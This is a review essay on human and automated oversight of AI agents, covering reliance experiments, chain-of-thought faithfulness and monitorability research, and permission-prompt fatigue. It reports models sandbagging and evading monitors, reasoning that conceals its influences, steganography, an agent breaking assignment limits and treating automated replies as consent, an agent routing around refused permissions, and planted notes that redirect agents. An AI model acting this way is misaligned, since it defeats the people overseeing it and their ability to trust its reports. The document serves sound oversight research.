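A human reviewer is especially useful when they know something the agent doesn't, such as which branches a colleague still needs. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning changes how people use such knowledge.

The researchers asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers and judge 40 candidates each, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. A formula determined the right answers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI system had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula. The researchers told participants that the system lacked this rating. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the system's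 recommendation, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

One group saw only the system's recommendation, another also saw a short passage of reasoning, and a third saw the recommendation with a long passage that reached the same conclusion by three routes. When participants had the same information as the system, they agreed with it 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with the short passage and 90.7% with the long one. Once they knew more than the system, they agreed 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7% of the time, respectively. Those who had seen reasoning discounted the advice less, but the length of the reasoning made no clear difference.

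Access to the extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short passage and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people use less of what they know. The results point in that direction, but the effect is small, and part of it is due to a difference in starting accuracy. Reasoning slightly improved accuracy for the first 20 candidates, when deferring to the system was a good idea, so the groups shown reasoning had less left to gain.

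The effect appeared even though participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, a common remedy for over-reliance, and knew exactly what the system was missing. A user reviewing an agent's action usually has neither advantage.

### Evidence without the conclusion

Unlike an explanation, a source gives the reviewer something to compare with the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious chatbot. Participants did not know that the chatbot was right half of the time. Its replies included an explanation, three source links, both, or neither.

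| The reply included | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones.

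Explanations may help people more than sources when the chatbot is usually right. In the experiment, people were right about 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the chatbot had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. They would also have missed more errors with explanations, so the choice again depends on the stakes.

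Sources also help less than they could because many people don't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on a question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). The presence of links raised average confidence across all participants, even when the answer was wrong.

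Explanations were more useful when they contained a mistake that was easy to spot. One reply answered yes to the Brazil question, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million. Participants got 30.3% of the questions right when explanations were contradictory in this way, compared with 16.7% when a wrong answer had a consistent explanation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people checking facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers varied how much of this people saw. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low and only 60.5% of its verdicts were correct.

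Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only statistically significant improvement from any form of help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters did not see, was correct. It made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong (61.5% without the evidence, 64.0% with it). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

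Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, which neither helped nor misled them. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers suspect that many raters gave up on it.

The benefit of quotations did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences. Showing the full reasoning with verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than giving them no help. The raters had probably learned with practice to find the evidence themselves. Someone who checks the same kind of agent output every day may therefore need different help from someone who checks it once a month.

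### What the agent did not look at

Both experiments gave people good evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the links in their experiment were real, relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding the chatbot's mistake. But an agent that has reached a wrong answer may cite only pages that seem to support it.

One participant in the Microsoft studies said that citations push reviewers to follow the path the agent took, so they can judge that path but not the other sources on the web. Another participant could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. In the recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, which left its list incomplete even if every recipe on it was correct and had a working link.

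Missing steps are also harder to notice in reasoning than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one example of a model's moral judgment of a scene and said whether its reasoning contained an error. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the examples. People flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound examples, so some of the omissions they flagged were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common type of error in the uncorrected reasoning of six models that the researchers examined.

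The specification in the Microsoft studies was a partial answer. Its list of assumptions reminded people that the agent could have chosen differently, and its final version distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicted from those the agent had found no evidence for. Participants valued both features. However, the researchers wrote the list in these studies. An agent writing its own list would leave out any mistake it hadn't detected, such as skipping half of a page.

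### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

In the experiments by Chen, Kim and Jain and their colleagues, people followed an AI system's conclusion more readily when it came with reasons, which helped when the conclusion was right and hurt when it was wrong. The findings on sources are less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that links protected people against wrong answers. In the DeepMind study, quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that DeepMind's raters could search the web themselves, while Kim's participants were told not to, so links gave them a way to check answers that they otherwise lacked.

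The studies also use similar terms for different measures. Chen and colleagues treat agreement with the system as trust, which is appropriate only if one also knows how often the system was right. In the Microsoft studies, people's reported confidence changed but their error detection did not. Park and colleagues found that a confident tone made people less likely to flag errors but left their stated trust unchanged, so a survey of trust would have missed the harm.

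People's preferences are no better a guide to what helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same solutions, some with planted errors, in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in plain step-by-step text. They also raised more false alarms with the formats they preferred. Participants in the Microsoft study seemed partly aware of this conflict, since they liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking.

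Most of these people were judging answers to questions, which differs from deciding whether to approve an action such as deleting a branch. In the four-interface experiment, people did review approval requests, and extra evidence helped them, but the experiment did not test the effect of showing them the agent's reasoning.

Two follow-ups to the DeepMind study tested whether advice from an AI system helps people oversee AI on a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three projects, so they are not fully independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but showed no statistically significant gain on those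 it got wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) included tasks in which raters judged AI agents' plans as safe or unsafe. They compared the majority answers of three raters when the raters had no help, when they saw up to three candidate answers with reasons from one model, and when they saw a mostly filled-in breakdown of the question from another. Across all tasks, raters corrected fewer of the models' errors when they had help. On questions that the first model got wrong, their accuracy was 36.7% without its candidate answers and 20.6% with them. On questions that the second model got wrong, their accuracy was 36.2% without its breakdown and 21.8% with it.

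Raters judged detailed unsafe plans correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the breakdown. In other words, they approved about 10%, 19% and 15% of these plans. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. Accuracy on safe plans rose with either kind of help, so raters who had help approved more of both the safe and the unsafe plans.

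## Can an agent's stated reasoning be trusted as an account of why it acts?

People are more likely to accept a conclusion that comes with reasons, so it matters whether an agent's stated reasons are why it acted. A model generates its stated reasoning one word fragment at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasoning mentions the factor that decided the action.

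### Faithfulness and monitorability

Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes what caused the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect misconduct.

An agent's reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose the agent that deletes old branches has read a note in the project files telling it to clear the server. In its reasoning, the agent omits the note and writes that the remote branches look abandoned and the project would be tidier without them. This account is unfaithful because the note prompted the deletion. But a reader who sees the words "remote branches" learns that the agent is about to delete shared work, and can stop it. Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, if it records every real influence in a private shorthand that readers can't understand.

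Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need to write to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe its computation. To find out whether the written steps matter, researchers alter them and check whether the answer gets worse. Finally, a model may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. Researchers look for this by rewording the text while keeping its meaning. If performance drops, that suggests the exact words carried information a reader can't see. Davies and Bearman report that no leading developer publishes results for all three.

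Davies and Bearman treat faithfulness as a requirement for useful monitoring. The branch example suggests that this requirement is too strict, and that an agent's stated reasoning can be wrong about its motive but still reveal its plan.

### The hint experiment

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from one experimental design. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they count the answer as influenced by the hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

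Anthropic reported that rate for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 study, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old. An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), found 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in extended reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts Anthropic's figures, measured DeepSeek-R1 again and got 74.8%. It attributes the difference from Anthropic's 39% to blunter hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate depends on both the model and the test, so it makes little sense to quote one as a fixed property of the model.

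Young's main experiment covered 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. A second automated method of judging the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%, so even the average is quite uncertain. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

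| What the hint claims | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

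The stated reasoning most often mentioned the hints that looked like cheating, which is somewhat reassuring. But an agent at work probably encounters gentler hints more often, such as an earlier decision it is inclined to stick to or a user who clearly hopes for a certain result.

Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) give a score for unfaithful thinking. Davies and Bearman say these scores, which come from Anthropic's own evaluations, show that the problem persists but lessens in more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not systematically include such tests.

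### Influences that arrive through tools

The hint experiment puts the hint in the question, but an agent gets most of its information from files, emails and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to an agent's situation. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They planted evidence of the user's leanings in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, using the same wording in both places. Some of the evidence was a plain summary, and some was raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

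In every version, between 43% and 58% of answers across the models followed the user's leaning. But for all 15 models, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed it for seven models, in some cases only because the reasoning recorded tailoring less often when the evidence was in the user's message.

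Tailoring an opinion isn't misconduct in itself, and the researchers scripted the single tool call rather than letting the model choose it. But the vendor's note that misled the agent in the invoice case came through a tool. If the pattern extends to planted instructions, an agent's stated reasoning is least informative about influences that the user didn't write and may never have seen.

### Why researchers want reasoning to stay readable

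In 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and other organisations jointly argued for protecting this imperfect source (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Their core argument concerns how most current language models compute. To produce each word fragment, the model passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it back as text. Reasoning that needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the written text at some point. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to write this reasoning in language people can follow.

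If the worst kinds of misconduct need long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the agent's written reasoning. Models often write out their thinking on easier tasks too, and agents about to cheat have written sentences as plain as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues consider this habit useful but unreliable. They also point out that developers commonly reward reasoning models for the final result and not for the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal intentions that the model has learned in training to keep out of its answers.

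They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. In October 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues) offered one such measure. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high, but the measure covers only default behaviour, not attempts to evade a monitor.

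### Detection with and without the reasoning

OpenAI tests monitorability more directly, with a suite of evaluations from December 2025 that it has since extended. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they work. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which method it used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. OpenAI varies what the monitor can see (the reasoning, the actions and outputs, or everything) and how much effort the first model puts into reasoning, which changes the length of that reasoning.

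The score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor recognises by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. For a test of misconduct, with *U* for the unsafe approval rate and *L* for the legitimate approval rate, that is

score = (1 − *U*) × *L*.

A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of harmless work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally helped them more. The advantage depends on the kind of misconduct. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually obvious, so a monitor can catch many of them without reading the reasoning. Deliberately poor work is much harder to detect from actions alone, because it looks like an honest mistake.

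Anthropic's 2025 study found that unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but both could be true, because long reasoning can give a monitor plenty of evidence overall and still omit a particular hint. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models.

Seeing an agent's reasoning also helps a monitor less when the influence on the agent comes through tools. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to the user, and access to the reasoning detectably helped it only when the evidence of the user's leanings was in the user's own message. An older, weaker monitor also benefited when the evidence came through a tool.

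### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

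The caveat about adversarial tests applies more to the findings on evasion than to the overall decline, because the decline also appeared in ordinary tests where nobody encouraged evasion. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than Sol's. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions did better on it. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal, longer length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. One of these two tests used health questions in which a patient's opinion swayed the answer. Astra's reasoning presented the conclusion as if Astra had reached it independently, which is the failure that the hint experiment is designed to detect.

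In the adversarial tests, OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on purpose and avoid detection. On one set of questions, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. In a separate test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and merely mentioning a monitor led the model to write less and made it harder to catch. Letting the monitor see the actions as well restored detection in that test and reduced evasion to almost nothing in tests of sabotage. It did not solve deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

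OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra had to solve hard maths problems in secret alongside a programming task, a monitor that saw everything always detected it. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It argues that a model could write down only the innocent parts of a harmful task, much as a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it for train times. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor in that test was looking for the working itself.

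### What makes reasoning less informative

Training can make an agent's stated reasoning less trustworthy. If developers penalise suspicious sentences in the reasoning, a model may learn to omit them but keep the behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that weaker pressures might have a similar effect. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also change the reasoning.

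OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but it found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 word fragments long, Astra followed instructions about the text in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one test, Astra was asked to think about anything except the history question it had been given. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

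A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested this with maths competition problems that models had to answer without any written reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. New designs could increase this unwritten reasoning by letting a model repeat internal steps without producing text. News reports suggested that Astra uses such a design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman.

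OpenAI is also confident that changes in design don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and one of its researchers attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for that explanation. It notes that in OpenAI's earlier research, more training of the relevant kind reduced such control, whereas Astra's control grew during training. Nobody outside the company can settle the question from published evidence. If OpenAI is right, other developers should expect the same decline as their models improve. Google DeepMind has already described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative.

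Even informative reasoning helps only the people who can read it. Developers have reasons to keep the original text private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's API returns summaries instead. A summary can also leave out the sentence that matters, and sometimes there is no summary. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattack tasks. The institute did not establish whether ordinary customers have the same problem.

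The agent's final message is a poor replacement for its reasoning text because it often leaves out influences that the reasoning mentions. In Young's experiment, a rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend publishing the original reasoning, because companies will be tempted to train it to look respectable once customers can read it.

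### Worth preserving, but not enough to rely on

Korbak and colleagues also set out much of the case against relying on stated reasoning. If a task doesn't require written steps, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model is safe. This limit matters for everyday approval requests, because deleting a branch or sending a file takes almost no planning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a robust argument for a system's safety based on this kind of monitoring will require significant advances.

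Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that the method "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported. The lack of a substitute is a good reason to preserve readable reasoning, but it doesn't make any particular piece of reasoning more reliable.

### What a reviewer can use it for

UK AISI ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with Astra. In a set of runs chosen because the model was likely to overstep, its reasoning considered the limits of the assignment every time, but it often broke them anyway. So a sentence about respecting a rule is poor evidence that the agent will respect it. Reasoning can still help a reviewer interpret an agent's actions. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases its original reasoning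 showed that it had recognised them as automated. A reviewer who read only the actions might have mistaken an automated reply for consent.

Alarming statements should therefore count for more than reassuring ones. If an agent writes that it is working around a restriction, the reviewer has reason to stop it, even if the motive it gives is wrong. If it writes that the remote branches look abandoned, the reviewer can check who last changed them and when. If it writes that the user has already agreed, the reviewer can look for the message in which they did. Reviewers can use stated reasoning to decide what to check, but not as proof that the action is safe. The same caution applies to software that reads the reasoning, since at least one automated reviewer did worse when it could see the agent's own words.

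An agent's stated reasoning can also leave out things that influenced it. The reasoning may never mention the vendor's note that led the agent to attach the raw invoice rows, so the reviewer needs a separate record of what the agent read.

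## How well do people review when requests keep coming?

In most of the experiments described so far, people knew their job was to judge an agent's work, and much of it was wrong. Someone using an agent at work has their own task to finish, and approval requests interrupt it dozens of times a day. Nearly all of these requests are harmless.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest study of people in a similar position comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this August article, the company announced that an automated reviewer would replace manual approval as the default in its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was of their answers to permission prompts. Partway through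 each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

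Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the choice wasn't random, the sessions with more than 50 prompts may have belonged to testers who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Without fatigue, the overall approval rate would have been only about three points lower.

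The main strength of the design is that the testers didn't know its purpose. People who know they are being tested on dangerous commands will look for them, so their behavior doesn't show how they would review otherwise. The main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Testers who assume the project is disposable have little reason to protect it, while a programmer may be more careful with code they have worked on for a year, though that programmer may also be busier and see far more prompts.

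Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless requests, so readers cannot calculate the gap between their approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests. If the testers approved 97% of harmless requests, the same share that Claude Code users approve of all prompts, the gap would be about 11 percentage points. Even the least informative screen in the four-interface experiment produced a gap of 37 points. Finally, the company had an interest in the result, since a poor score for people supports the product change that the article announces.

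### What approval rates in daily use can show

Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article on the automated reviewer. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

Like the earlier 93%, the 97% is compatible with careful review, since most requests are probably harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible.

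The comparison with plans shows that users are willing to say no, but it doesn't show that they should reject single commands more often. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer a different approach. A request to run the project's tests gives them much less to object to. Rejecting a plan before work begins also wastes little work. Unlike these figures, the controlled study includes a request that everyone should have refused.

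Users' settings are better evidence, because someone who has switched off a check is certainly not reviewing at that point. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. An allow-rule lets the agent run any command matching a pattern without asking the user. A narrow rule might cover only a tool that formats code. But 5% of users had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts a program such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad as the first, since an agent can write a Python script that does almost anything.

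Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of users had effectively given the agent free use of the command line. If they are shares of only those with a rule, the figure is about 24%. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, which may be a much smaller concession than turning off every check.

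*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines why people do this. Its title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs everything without asking. Of the 290 reports about agents and files it studied, 105 described problems to which user review contributed. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The researchers conclude that prompts that are both excessive and uninformative drive users to allow everything. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval causes no trouble.

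Switching the prompts off can be sensible. In the four-interface experiment, the median decision with the plainest screen took 16 seconds. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a user who spends that long on each prompt reads for about four and a half hours before reaching a harmful one, and may then miss it. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much damage the command would do, which users usually have to guess.

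### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users can watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study measured both habits in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

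Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. It uses the finding to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, a position that also suits a company selling agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says the claim that nobody reviews anything is too simple.

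The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it first appears. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt instead of interrupting, so some of the increase may be objections that users would otherwise have made at the prompt. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards manual approval.

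Users' reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Some users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Corrections may well include stopping something harmful, but the published list has no separate category for that.

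Heavy users may also have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case the figures partly compare different people rather than the same people before and after gaining experience. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

Less intervention isn't necessarily worse, because a careful supervisor has less to correct if an agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by a model, doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

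Watching can replace approval only where the user has time to notice a mistake and a way to undo it. Someone who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a command that deletes a colleague's remote branches finishes before anyone can react. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents outside Claude Code, some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

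The figures fit both lost vigilance and a sensible change in how people review, and probably reflect some of each. They measure how often people intervened, but not how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

### What practitioners look at, doubt and refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, also examines the same behaviour, using interviews with 18 people and then a survey of 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could often choose several answers.

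Most respondents check the agent's work after it is done, with 73.9% reviewing the changes themselves and 67.0% looking at the reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. They give approval requests less attention. About half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skim them, 31.8% look for one detail, such as the file name, and 20.6% approve by default. Most are more careful when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%), or when they didn't expect the request (63.6%).

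In the survey, 62.6% of respondents also had doubts about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. Yet 73.0% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour. The interviewees had to explain their understanding aloud, and nearly half described it as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and other "observable things".

| Kind of access or action | Share who would never allow it |
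|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights over the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Respondents are also less likely to agree when a request doesn't fit the task (67.3%), and almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. This seems reasonable for a single request but is a poor guide to a sequence of them. In the invoice case, the agent read a vendor's note and some raw invoice rows before it did anything that would have looked risky on this list.

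The practitioners described approval fatigue, though fewer reported it than the controlled study would suggest. A third of them said they had become less careful about requests over time, while 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. One interviewee began by worrying about each request and "stopped caring" once they all looked similar. Another, with three hours to deliver something, would read nothing and test the result later. A third interviewee refused several requests while fixing a fault, then found that the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, an experience that may teach people that refusing achieves little.

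The 70.1% who say they pay close attention are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% who refused a dangerous command. People tend to overstate their own diligence, and the survey's volunteers, who came from professional networks and online forums, may care more about permissions than most. Both figures could still be roughly right if practitioners look closely at unusual requests and skim those that resemble earlier ones. They would then be at risk of missing a harmful command that looks routine.

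*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools not treat repeated approval as a preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from past clicks might infer that a user wants all similar commands to run, when the user was only tired or in a hurry.

### Habituation and rare dangers

Psychologists distinguish two effects that are easy to confuse here. One is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. The other makes people miss things that rarely occur, even when they are searching for them.

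In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a well-known field experiment on habituation, Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Some versions were politely worded or had buttons emphasizing that the choice was voluntary, and others looked more like the licence agreements that people must accept before installing software. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more likely users were to consent. Indifference to privacy is an unlikely explanation, since these people had chosen to use a privacy tool. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that years of compulsory agreements had trained users to accept without reading.

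People in that experiment already had the habit when they arrived. The same may be true of the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands early in a session, because they had dismissed thousands of dialogs in their lives before they saw the agent's first prompt.

People heed some warnings much more than others. Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malware and fraudulent sites, while Chrome users continued past 70.2% of those about insecure connections. A warning's design seems to matter a great deal, and the rate of false alarms probably does too. An approval dialog that looks the same for running a test and wiping a disk doesn't help users see which action is riskier.

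*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the standard demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up the search sooner when tools were rare. They knew what they were looking for and had no other task, so distraction and misunderstanding don't explain the result.

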